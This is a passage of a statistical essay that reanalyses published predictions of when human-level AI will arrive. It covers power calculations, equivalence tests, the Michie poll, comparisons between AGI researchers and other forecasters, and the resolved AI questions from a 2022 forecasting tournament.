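For lead times of 16 to 25 years, the one band with exact counts, the "expert" share (21 of 62, or 33.9%) was 5.5 percentage points lower than the "non-expert" share (13 of 33, or 39.4%). The standard error measures how far such a gap typically strays from its true value by chance. Writing p1 and p2 for the two shares and n1 and n2 for the two sample sizes:

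standard error = √[p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2]

= √[0.339 × 0.661/62 + 0.394 × 0.606/33] = 0.104, or 10.4 points

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 20 points, on either side of the observed gap, from 26 points lower for "experts" to 15 points higher. The counts are roughly compatible with any true gap in that range, so "experts" might have been much less likely than "non-experts" to make predictions in the 16-to-25-year band, or noticeably more likely. If there were no true gap, chance would produce one of at least 5.5 points about 60% of the time.

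The same standard error gives the size of gap that these samples could reliably detect:

detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × 10.4 = 29 points

The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 adds enough distance for 80% of samples to pass it. The exact answer shifts by a few points depending on the shares themselves, so about 30 points is a fair summary. If 34% of one group chose the band, around 64% of the other would have had to choose it. Smaller true gaps would usually have gone unnoticed:

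| True gap | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% |
| 10 points | 16% |
| 20 points | 48% |
| 30 points | 82% |

In August 2012, a commenter was more than 95% confident that a formal analysis would find no difference. That prediction was fairly likely to be right, because even if the true gap were ten points, a test on this band would have missed it about five times in six.

Mislabelled entries make a difference even harder to detect. If about ten entries were in the wrong group, as Grace counted, the gap between the labelled groups would be only about 73% of the true gap. Experts and non-experts would then have had to differ by about 40 points for the labelled groups to differ by 30.

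A comparison of average lead times uses more of the data, because every prediction counts and not just those in one band. If both groups have the same standard deviation, the formula becomes:

detectable gap = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(1/62 + 1/33) = 0.60 × standard deviation

Assuming a standard deviation of 30 years, the two groups' true averages would have had to differ by about 18 years for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would have detected a true difference of ten years, which would matter to most people making plans, only about one time in three.

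The 30-year spread is a guess, slightly above the published spreads of 26 and 27 years, which leave out dates beyond 2100. With those later dates included, the spread could easily reach 50 years, and the detectable gap would then be 30 years. One extreme answer can also shift the average in a group of 33. If 32 people give lead times averaging 30 years and one gives 200, that one answer raises the average by about five years.

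Armstrong and Sotala were really judging the whole shape of the two histograms, and for that the usual tool is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each lead time, one works out what share of each group predicted AI within that many years. Perhaps 20% of one group and 30% of the other said ten years or less, then 55% and 60% said twenty-five years or less, and so on. The test uses the largest gap between the two running totals, wherever it occurs. For samples of this size, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds:

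1.36 × √(1/62 + 1/33) = 0.29, or 29 points

This is the gap that would have to appear in the samples, whereas the 30 points calculated earlier was a true gap. In the single-band comparison, an observed gap of about 20 points would have been enough. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test requires a larger gap because it searches every lead time for the largest one, so a big gap is more likely to turn up by chance. People also like round numbers such as 20 and 50 years, and when many predictions tie, the standard threshold is somewhat stricter than it needs to be.

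The test is particularly weak at detecting differences among very long predictions. If 5% of "experts" and 20% of "non-experts" had placed AI more than 75 years away, "non-experts" would have been four times as likely to expect no AI in their lifetimes. But the running totals would differ by only 15 percentage points at 75 years, about half the gap needed for significance.

AI Impacts took essentially the same measurement when it compared predictions from before and after 2000. The group sizes it lists add up to 18 early predictors and 41 late ones. The largest gap was about 15 points, far below the 38-point threshold for samples of those sizes. If the two periods did not differ, a gap at least that large would still appear over 90% of the time.

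### Why the real power was lower

All these formulas assume that the entries are independent, but many on the list weren't. If the same person gives the same date in a book and two interviews, the list gains three entries but little more information than one would provide. AI Impacts dropped duplicates and any further predictions that a person made within ten years of an earlier one. Together with other deletions and a few additions, this reduced the list from 95 entries to 65. If the original 95 held as much information as 65 independent predictions, split in the same proportions, the detectable gaps would rise from about 29 points to 35 and from 18 years to 22.

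The five people Grace found in both groups also bring the two averages closer together, leaving a smaller difference to detect.

Predictors may also have influenced one another. A little copying does a surprising amount of damage, because it affects every pair of predictions in a group. If r is the average correlation between entries in the same group (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are all copies), then:

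effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Nobody has measured r for these predictions. If it were 0.05, which would be hard to spot by reading them, the 62 "expert" predictions would be equivalent to only 15 independent predictions, and the 33 "non-expert" ones to 13. The smallest detectable difference in average lead times would then be about 32 years instead of 18.

That calculation assumes people follow others in their own group, as when AGI researchers talk mainly to one another. An influence that shifts both groups the same way, such as a well-known book about Moore's law, mostly cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. If journalists take their dates from researchers, the two averages will be close however large the samples are.

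Mixing predictions about different kinds of events also makes a difference harder to detect, though less dramatically, because it adds to the spread of the dates. If this mixing accounted for half of the variance, predictions about one clearly defined event would have a standard deviation of 21 years instead of 30. Samples of the same sizes could then have revealed a difference as small as 13 years.

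### Sixty-three answers in one row

One survey in the dataset shows how much information the list discarded. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, asked colleagues when they expected computers to match adult human intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, traced the questionnaire through archives. Michie first gave it to the participants in a small conference at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972, on the first day and again on the last. He then sent it to 67 British and American computer scientists. Michie (1973) charted the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, and described the respondents as working in or close to the field. He acknowledged that these were "samples of subjective opinion", for want of any objective basis for a forecast.

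Armstrong listed the answers in his 2013 post on Sotala's behalf:

| Years until human-level AI | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

The answers add up to 63, so four of the 67 respondents presumably skipped this question. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article reporting the survey explains little else about the method.

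Under Armstrong's rule for surveys, the 63 answers appear to have entered the list as a single prediction, their median of 50 years. That prediction may be listed twice. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) noticed a second survey entry, credited to Firschein and Coles, that looked like an accidental copy. Its source appears to be *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), a conference paper that printed what seem to be Michie's results. Apart from this poll, Grace counted only eleven predictions from before 1980 in the dataset. The poll had almost six times as many respondents but supplied only one or two entries.

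Entering the 63 answers separately would have changed the comparison but increased its power only slightly. If both entries for the poll carried the "expert" label, and everyone who answered "20 years" belongs in the 16-to-25-year band, replacing the two entries with the individual answers gives 123 "expert" predictions, 37 of them in the band. The "expert" share falls from 34% to 30%, and the gap between the groups grows from 5.5 points to about 9. The detectable gap shrinks from 29 points to 26, because there are still only 33 "non-experts". Even with an unlimited number of "experts", it would be 24 points.

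The poll also shows that small samples can reveal a difference if the difference is large enough. The six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' edited list all had lead times under 30 years, whereas 46 of the 63 respondents in Michie's poll answered 50 years or more. Six people drawn at random from Michie's respondents would all have answered under 30 years less than once in a thousand times. The comparison is rough, since some of the six made their predictions well before 1972 and Michie's options were coarse. Grace suggested that some respondents who would have said 35 years may have had to round up to 50, but many would have had to do so to explain the result.

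A more likely explanation is that people who publish a date differ from people who give one when asked. Armstrong made this argument in his post after sorting the rest of the database into Michie's categories and finding the poll clearly more pessimistic, though he treated the poll as a single data point. AI Impacts later compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. About half the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than the statements, and the others gave about the same dates.

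More data would not have removed this selection bias. Power calculations account only for chance, and a list of 6,000 published predictions would still leave out the people who never made one. If short predictions are the ones that get published, experts and non-experts on such a list could look alike because both groups were selected in the same way.

### Testing for sameness

Researchers who compare two groups and find no difference can report that. To claim that no difference exists, or none that matters, they need data that rule out differences large enough to matter. "Indistinguishable" can mean either. The word accurately described what Armstrong and Sotala could see in their graphs, but they also wrote that "there seems to be no such thing as an ‘AI expert’ for timeline predictions", and samples of this size can't support that claim.

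An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict this. Small samples rarely contradict it. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The researcher decides in advance on the largest gap that would not matter, called the margin, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large. The groups count as equivalent only if the data contradict that assumption in both directions. In practice, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one in each direction, each with a 5% risk of error.

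Take a margin of 10 points for the share of predictions in the 16-to-25-year band. The 90% interval is:

−5.5 ± 1.645 × 10.4 = −5.5 ± 17.1

The interval for the difference runs from about 23 points lower for "experts" to 12 points higher. It extends past the 10-point margin at both ends, so the data fail the equivalence test. They would have failed even if the two shares had been identical, because the interval would then have run from 17 points lower to 17 points higher. Graphs like these could not have established equivalence to within 10 points, however closely they matched.

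A margin of 10 points is only one reasonable choice, and it is too late to fix one in advance for data published in 2012. But the data don't establish equivalence at any margin below about 23 points, so calling the groups equivalent would mean treating 34% and 56% as practically the same.

The test also shows how much data the claim would have needed. If the true gap is zero, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of passing, the number of predictions in each group is:

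n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × p(1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the share in the band for both groups together, 34 of 95 or 36%. With a margin of 0.10, n is about 394 per group, or nearly 800 independent predictions in all. Keeping the original proportions of experts to non-experts would take about 870, nine times as many as Armstrong and Sotala had. If the true gap were the observed 5.5 points, still within the margin but much closer to its edge, each group would need more than 1,400 predictions.

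Showing that two groups' average lead times differ by less than five years would take about 617 predictions in each group, again assuming a standard deviation of 30 years. Detecting a ten-year gap would take fewer predictions, with 142 in each group giving an 80% chance of finding it. Wang and Potter's search had found only 95 dates, so the published record in 2012 was too small even for that, and samples that large would have had to come from surveys.

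## The same predictions sorted by the predictor's field

In May 2015, a year before Grace published her correction, AI Impacts released an edited version of the dataset and sorted the predictors by what they worked on. The sorting was quick and the groups are tiny, but no one has come closer to the comparison of experts with non-experts that Armstrong and Sotala thought they had made.

### What AI Impacts changed

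Besides the duplicates and repeat predictions, AI Impacts removed entries that didn't seem to be about general AI. It also removed the survey summaries because it considered a survey's median and one person's public statement too different to list together. It then added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. The deleted entries remain on a separate sheet, most with a reason for the deletion.

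AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a less obvious problem with a few entries. Someone had apparently asked a group of people whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The original list recorded the "within 70 years" answers as predictions of AI in 70 years and left out the other answers. If the question had said 40 years, the same opinions would have added some predictions of 40 years instead. The list also included Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not the opposing bet by the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. AI Impacts tried to remove this bias and thought it had at least partly succeeded.

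The edits left the median of Armstrong's single dates at 2030 but raised the mean from 2040 to 2046.

AI Impacts also read the statements differently. Its main measure, the "minimum probable year", is the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. If someone said that AI would arrive in about 2045, AI Impacts recorded 2045. If someone said only that AI wouldn't be here by 2080, it recorded no minimum probable year and put 2080 in a separate column for years in which people thought AI unlikely.

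This measure can make people look more pessimistic than they are, because it depends on what they happened to say. Someone who expects AI by 2020 is listed under 2060 if they agree with an interviewer that AI will exist by then, and someone who writes that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is listed under 3000. The median minimum probable year is 2037, seven years later than the median of Armstrong's dates. The measure could also create false differences between groups. If interviewers asked AI researchers about nearer years than they asked philosophers, the two groups could have different medians even if their beliefs were identical.

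### Four groups of people

AI Impacts divided the predictors into artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) called the procedure "quick and imprecise". It relied mostly on what her collaborator Paul Christiano knew about the fields and the people, along with some web searches. Christiano didn't think he had looked at the predicted dates before sorting, but Grace said he probably already knew some of them.

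| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | Predictions before 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 0 | – |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 7 | 1988 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 8 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 3 | 2036 |

The medians for predictions made since 2000 span about seventy years, although most of that range comes from the six "others". Predictions from before 2000 are harder to interpret because AI researchers gave the earliest dates but also made their predictions especially early.

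Sorting predictors when some of their predictions are already known is most likely to introduce bias where the categories are vague. Grace found it hard to distinguish a futurist from someone "merely pronouncing on the future". She suspected that Christiano's idea of a futurist depended partly on how confident a person was about futuristic technology. If so, predicting an early date could have helped place someone among the futurists, and the group's optimism would partly result from the sorting. With six people in each group, moving one or two could change the medians considerably. The division between AGI researchers and other AI researchers should be less prone to this bias, since people's publications and projects usually show which group they belong to.

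These two groups of researchers are also the largest. For almost any year this century, the share expecting AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher among AGI researchers than in the other group. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* ranks the people in each group by optimism and compares those at the same rank. The gap between their predictions grows from about five years for the most optimistic to at least sixty for the most pessimistic.

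AI Impacts hadn't checked whether AGI researchers gave earlier dates simply because they had made their predictions earlier, but its own records make this unlikely. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* describes Alexander Kruel's interviews with 37 experts, which started in 2011 and probably finished in 2012. He asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The dataset includes 27 of them, of whom AI Impacts classed 10 as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers. If later editing removed none of these 23 researchers, they supplied 23 of the 29 researchers' predictions since 2000.

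Most of the AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the interviews answered much the same question at about the same time, so their predictions are far easier to compare than those in the original dataset. AI Impacts gives medians of 2031 for the AGI researchers interviewed and 2062 for the other AI researchers, a wider gap than in the dataset as a whole. But the comparison depends heavily on whom one man chose to interview and who agreed to answer him.

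### How a two-way comparison hides the differences

A year after AI Impacts released the edited dataset, Armstrong replaced his original graphs with new ones based on its four groups, and Grace published them in her correction of Armstrong and Sotala. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought it showed a few patterns. AGI researchers were optimistic and looked much like futurists, while the "others" were pessimistic. Every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

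He gave only percentages. The last column below is a reconstruction, using the smallest whole numbers that round to his figures.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Reconstructed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
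| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

The counts are probably close to the real ones. Combined, they give exactly the 36% and 22% that Armstrong reported for everyone, and each group is within one of the size AI Impacts lists for all years combined (13, 23, 14 and 9). The similar group sizes also mean that Armstrong's table includes predictions from before 2000, unlike the medians of 2033 and 2051.

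The reconstruction allows a comparison similar to the one from 2012, but of people instead of methods. If both kinds of researcher count as experts and everyone else as a non-expert, 13 of 35 experts (37%) and 8 of 23 non-experts (35%) placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead. Judging by those two figures alone, the groups look indistinguishable, as Armstrong and Sotala said.

Yet each side of the comparison combines two quite different groups, one more optimistic and one more pessimistic, that offset each other. The experts' 37% combines 54% for AGI researchers with 27% for other AI researchers, and the non-experts' 35% combines 47% for futurists with 13% for others. Even if the expert column had been filled in correctly in 2012, the comparison might well have led to the same conclusion, and the claim that experts resemble non-experts would still have been misleading about most of the people on the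 list.

The resemblance is weaker for very long lead times. Six of the 35 researchers (17%) placed AI more than 75 years away, compared with 7 of the other 23 predictors (30%). Without the AGI researchers, who almost never gave such dates, the figure for AI researchers is 23%, close to the futurists' 20%. The difference comes mainly from four people among the "others".

### Whether the differences could be chance

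The similarity is poorly established because there are only 58 predictions. The 95% interval for the gap in the 10-to-25-year band runs from 23 points lower for researchers to 28 points higher, so the data are consistent with a difference of 20 points in either direction.

The differences between the four groups are not secure either. Grace reported that about 85% of AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. With 13 AGI researchers, that must be 11 of them. By definition, about half of the 16 other AI researchers, or 8, were also on the optimistic side of their own median. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts like these, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven:

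11 of 13 against 8 of 16: p = 0.11

A difference like this would therefore arise by chance about one time in nine if AGI researchers and other AI researchers had the same views. The figure is approximate because the dividing line comes from the AI researchers' own dates. Armstrong's 10-to-25-year band gives a similar result. It includes 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers, with a p-value of 0.16.

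The largest contrast in his table is in the share of dates more than 75 years ahead, which is 1 of 13 for AGI researchers and 4 of 8 for "others". Its p-value is just under 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. But four groups and two bands allow twelve such comparisons, and the most striking of twelve would look like this fairly often by chance.

None of these tests had much power. If lead times have a standard deviation of 30 years, samples of 13 and 16 would reliably detect only a difference in averages of about 31 years or more. A real difference of 18 years, the gap between the two medians, would reach significance only about one time in three. The p-value of 0.11 is therefore compatible with AGI researchers expecting AI two decades sooner, and also with a much smaller difference.

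For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer from 72 respondents at AGI conferences in Oxford was 2040. The median was 2050 for 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors, and also for 26 members of the Greek association for AI. AGI researchers were again more optimistic, but by only ten years. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in each, which would make the groups look slightly more alike.

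Müller and Bostrom's remaining group, 43 people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, complicates any simple ranking by expertise. Müller and Bostrom described most of them as theorists who did no technical work and were often critical of claims that AI would be easy. Their median was 2048, two years earlier than that of the most cited AI researchers. But the groups were small, so differences or similarities of a few years could be due to chance, and the standard deviations ranged from 110 to 200 years because a few people gave extremely distant dates. AI Impacts also notes, without having looked into it closely, that a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute found little difference between people in computer science and those in other parts of academia.

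The evidence that AGI researchers expected AI sooner is therefore moderately good. Several sources show this pattern, although Kruel's interviews and the edited dataset mostly contain the same people. Estimates of the gap range from one to three decades. The same sources conflict on whether the predictions of AI researchers in general differed from those of people outside the field.

### Why AGI researchers might expect AI sooner

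Grace proposed three explanations. The first is that AGI researchers have better information. They may be close enough to the work to see that human-level AI is coming, while other AI researchers would find out later and the public later still. That would explain why other AI researchers' predicted dates fall between those of AGI researchers and outsiders.

AGI researchers may also be prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take. Only some people on the list are trying to build AGI, so it would directly affect only their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala cited research on this in 2012, noting that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it.

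Or optimists may simply be the people who enter the field. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has less reason to spend a career on it than someone who expects it in twenty years. Grace found it hard to imagine that this selection played no part at all. An invented example with 100 AI researchers shows that it could produce the whole gap:

| Expected year | All researchers | Enter AGI | Stay in other areas |
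|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 2040 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 2050 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 2070 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 2100 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| **Median** | **2050** | **2030** | **2050** |

In this example, nobody knows more than anyone else or changes their mind after joining a field, yet AGI researchers expect AI twenty years earlier than their colleagues. Because they are a minority, their leaving doesn't change the median for the remaining researchers. But a list with equal numbers from the two groups would have a median of about 2040, ten years earlier than the median for all 100 researchers. The real list has nearly as many AGI researchers as other AI researchers since 2000, so its overall median could be too early for the same reason.

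Grace considered whether the shapes of the curves could show which explanation was right. If AGI researchers underestimated how long their own work would take, their lead times might all be some fraction, such as half, of everyone else's. Selection would make their curve look like the optimistic part of the AI researchers' curve. Better information might rule out certain dates or draw their predictions into a narrower band. She concluded that all of these would produce similar graphs and roughly fit the data.

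The gap of five years at one end and sixty at the other fits several explanations. Halving everyone's lead time would take five years off a prediction of 10 years and sixty off a prediction of 120. Selection would also remove mostly distant dates, as would information that made those dates implausible. Information that narrowed the range at both ends fits less well. It should have made the most optimistic AGI researchers less optimistic than the most optimistic AI researchers, but they were more optimistic. However, the groups had only 13 and 16 people, so each end of the curves depends on one or two people.

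AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tries to put an upper limit on the effect of selection without separating it from other explanations. If nearly everything that distinguishes AGI researchers pushes their dates earlier, selection can't account for more than the total gap. The effect would then be at most about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. The argument fails if AGI researchers know something that makes AI look further off. For example, selection could have moved their dates thirty years earlier and better information ten years later, leaving a gap of twenty. AI Impacts admits that expertise could move predictions in either direction.

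Other answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey offer a little evidence that the planning fallacy isn't the full explanation. They asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median was 90% among the AGI conference participants and 50% among the most cited AI authors. The question is about what happens after AGI researchers succeed, so underestimating how long that will take shouldn't affect the answer much. General optimism about AI would affect it, and so would better information. The two groups also disagreed about how to reach human level, with 46% of the AGI participants and none of the most cited authors thinking that simulating a whole brain might be among the most useful approaches.

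Researchers gave similar explanations for a newer split between AI companies and universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people, mainly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025 about whether AI would automate AI research. Those at the companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher said that people inside the labs had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Others at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia to join them. Sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. Such exaggeration differs from the planning fallacy because an employee could repeat an exaggerated date in public without believing it.

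The interviews also suggest a bias that is not on Grace's list. A professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student said that anyone there who brought up such scenarios risked being ridiculed as a crackpot. If AI researchers in universities publish later dates than they believe, or avoid thinking about the question, then their bias explains part of the gap. AI Impacts had assigned most of the bias to AGI researchers because they were the smaller group. That is reasonable if selection causes the bias, but social pressure can affect a large group as easily as a small one. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues did not choose them at random, so the interviews are more useful for suggesting explanations than for measuring how much each one matters.

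Surveys could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could ask students when they expect AGI, before they choose a field, and then see who goes into AGI research. If the future AGI researchers had already given earlier dates, selection would explain at least that part of the gap. To test for the planning fallacy, they could ask AGI researchers how long a rival's approach would take as well as their own. A list of published statements doesn't allow either test, because it contains only one date per person, given after that person had chosen a career.

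### Who counts as an expert on dates

The reconstructed counts show how much the original question depends on the word "expert". The table divides the same 58 predictions in four ways.

| Who counts as an expert | 10 to 25 years: experts | Everyone else | More than 75 years: experts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and other AI researchers | 37% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| AGI researchers only | 54% | 31% | 8% | 27% |
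| AI researchers outside AGI only | 27% | 42% | 23% | 22% |
| All except "others" | 40% | 13% | 18% | 50% |

If only AGI researchers count as experts, experts are more likely than everyone else to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. If only other AI researchers count, experts are less likely to, and if both groups count, the difference almost disappears. There are so few predictions that any of these gaps could easily be due to chance. But even with a larger sample, the definition of "expert" would still determine which groups offset each other.

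AGI researchers may be the best group to rely on because they have thought most about what they are predicting. An AI researcher who improves speech recognition may know no more about human-level AI than an informed outsider. But the people closest to AGI are also the most strongly selected for optimism, which is an argument for using a broader group. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the same trade-off among today's predictors. It says the leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of systems, but suggests looking at AI researchers more widely, including academics, to reduce selection effects.

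Widening the group reduces the selection effect but doesn't eliminate it, because people who expect little progress from AI are less likely to enter any part of the field. It does give a definition that others can apply. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart counted people as experts if they had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered a survey in October 2023. A reader can check whether someone meets that standard without knowing what date they predicted, which isn't possible with Christiano's sorting. However, publishing a good paper on AI doesn't show that someone can predict its progress.

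Armstrong and Sotala described two ways in which AI might arrive, which call for different experts. If AI mainly requires hard work and money, people who know about chip production, budgets and large engineering projects may have as much to contribute as AI researchers. If it requires a new insight, they thought prediction would be much harder, and pointed out that mathematicians rarely predict when someone will solve a famous problem. A mathematician may understand the Riemann hypothesis better than almost anyone and still have no idea whether a proof is five or fifty years away.

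## Later comparisons of AI researchers with other forecasters

To test whether knowing a subject helps people predict it, researchers have to decide who the experts are before looking at any predictions, ask everyone the same questions with specific dates, and wait for the outcomes. Armstrong and Sotala's list met none of these conditions. Several later studies of AI forecasting meet the first two, and a few are now old enough that their answers have been scored. These studies borrow much of their design from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had already run such a test on political forecasts.

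### Specialists and dilettantes in politics

Tetlock published his results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*, after almost twenty years of work. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) counted about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects such as the growth of emerging markets and the risk of wars between states. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the participants typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field. Tetlock gave them three possible outcomes for an event, such as a government losing ground, holding steady or gaining at the next election. They rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, so ratings of 6, 3 and 1 meant probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

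He scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about one in ten events rated at 10% should occur. Discrimination measures how close the probabilities come to 100% for events that happen and 0% for events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

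Tetlock's experts barely outperformed a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and they did no better inside their own field than outside it. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) summarise Tetlock as finding that "dilettantes", the people forecasting outside their field, were no less accurate than the specialists. The 2012 histograms could not have provided a result about accuracy.

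Tetlock's dilettantes were well informed, though. He also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts. So general knowledge of politics seems to have helped a good deal, and further specialisation hardly at all. The journalists and amateurs on Armstrong and Sotala's list would probably fall somewhere between Tetlock's dilettantes and his students. If many of them read about AI for a living, finding that they match AI researchers would mean less than it seems to.

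One possible reason specialists gain so little, according to Moore and colleagues, is that detailed knowledge can raise people's confidence without raising their accuracy. They cite a 1965 study by Oskamp in which psychologists became more confident in their diagnoses as they read more about a patient's life, but their accuracy did not rise to match.

There are good objections to reading Tetlock's study as proof that experts can't forecast. Collins reports an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan that Tetlock asked only hard questions and offered only plausible answers, so nobody could earn credit for knowing that an economy wouldn't grow by a million per cent. Experts also had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get their cooperation. Moore and colleagues add that the experts lacked prompt feedback on their answers and training in using probabilities.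 These points explain why everyone's scores were low, but they explain less well why specialists did no better than dilettantes, since both groups worked under the same conditions. Specialists might still have drawn on more knowledge if they had been given a reason to.

Simple statistical rules were harder to excuse. Extrapolating the recent past beat the experts, and more sophisticated models beat them by a wide margin.

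### How superforecasters became a comparison group

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, addressed the problem of incentives with a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. It scored five research teams on hundreds of questions about world events, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

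The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.25.

Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, outperformed the other four teams by so much that IARPA stopped funding them after two years. Each year it put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into teams of "superforecasters". If they had reached the top mainly by luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the following year, but Tetlock and colleagues report that they didn't. A superforecaster is someone with a strong record on questions that have already resolved, whatever their knowledge of the subject. In the wider project, Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people on 344 questions and found that confidence exceeded accuracy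 by only about 3%, or 1% for people with both training and a team.

Superforecasters are a much better comparison group for AI researchers than the non-experts on the 2012 list. They have demonstrated forecasting skill, and they usually know less about AI than the researchers do. But they demonstrated that skill mostly on political and economic questions that resolved quickly. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that there is limited evidence that their advantage extends to technical questions.

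### The 2022 tournament and its resolved questions

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The experts came from all of these fields, so only some were AI specialists.

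By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, equivalent to about the 3rd percentile.

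The tournament was not large enough to rule out a modest difference. If all 169 people contributed equally good data, the formula used earlier for average lead times gives:

detectable gap = 2.8 × √(1/80 + 1/89) = 0.43 standard deviations

The corresponding figure for samples of 62 and 33 was 0.60, so the tournament improved on the 2012 comparison by less than one might expect. The real limit is probably higher than 0.43, because scoring experts only in their own field leaves fewer of them on each question, and because 38 outcomes are a small sample of what could have happened. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap of 1.82 to the public.

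The experts and superforecasters were less alike on AI. The institute published the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three are about benchmarks for language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

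| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, but experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If these figures are the probabilities that AI systems would do at least as well as they actually did, good forecasters should average about 50% over many such questions, because progress would exceed their median expectation about half the time.

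How surprising the averages are depends on how independent the four outcomes are. If they are fully independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would get a total that low with probability s⁴/24, where s is the sum of the four probabilities. That is about one in a thousand for the superforecasters (s = 0.389) and one in 25 for the experts (s = 0.985). But a general improvement in language models raises all the scores together. In the extreme case, where the four outcomes are effectively one event, the probabilities become roughly one in ten and one in four. The superforecasters clearly did badly, but it is harder to tell whether the experts were badly calibrated or a little unlucky.

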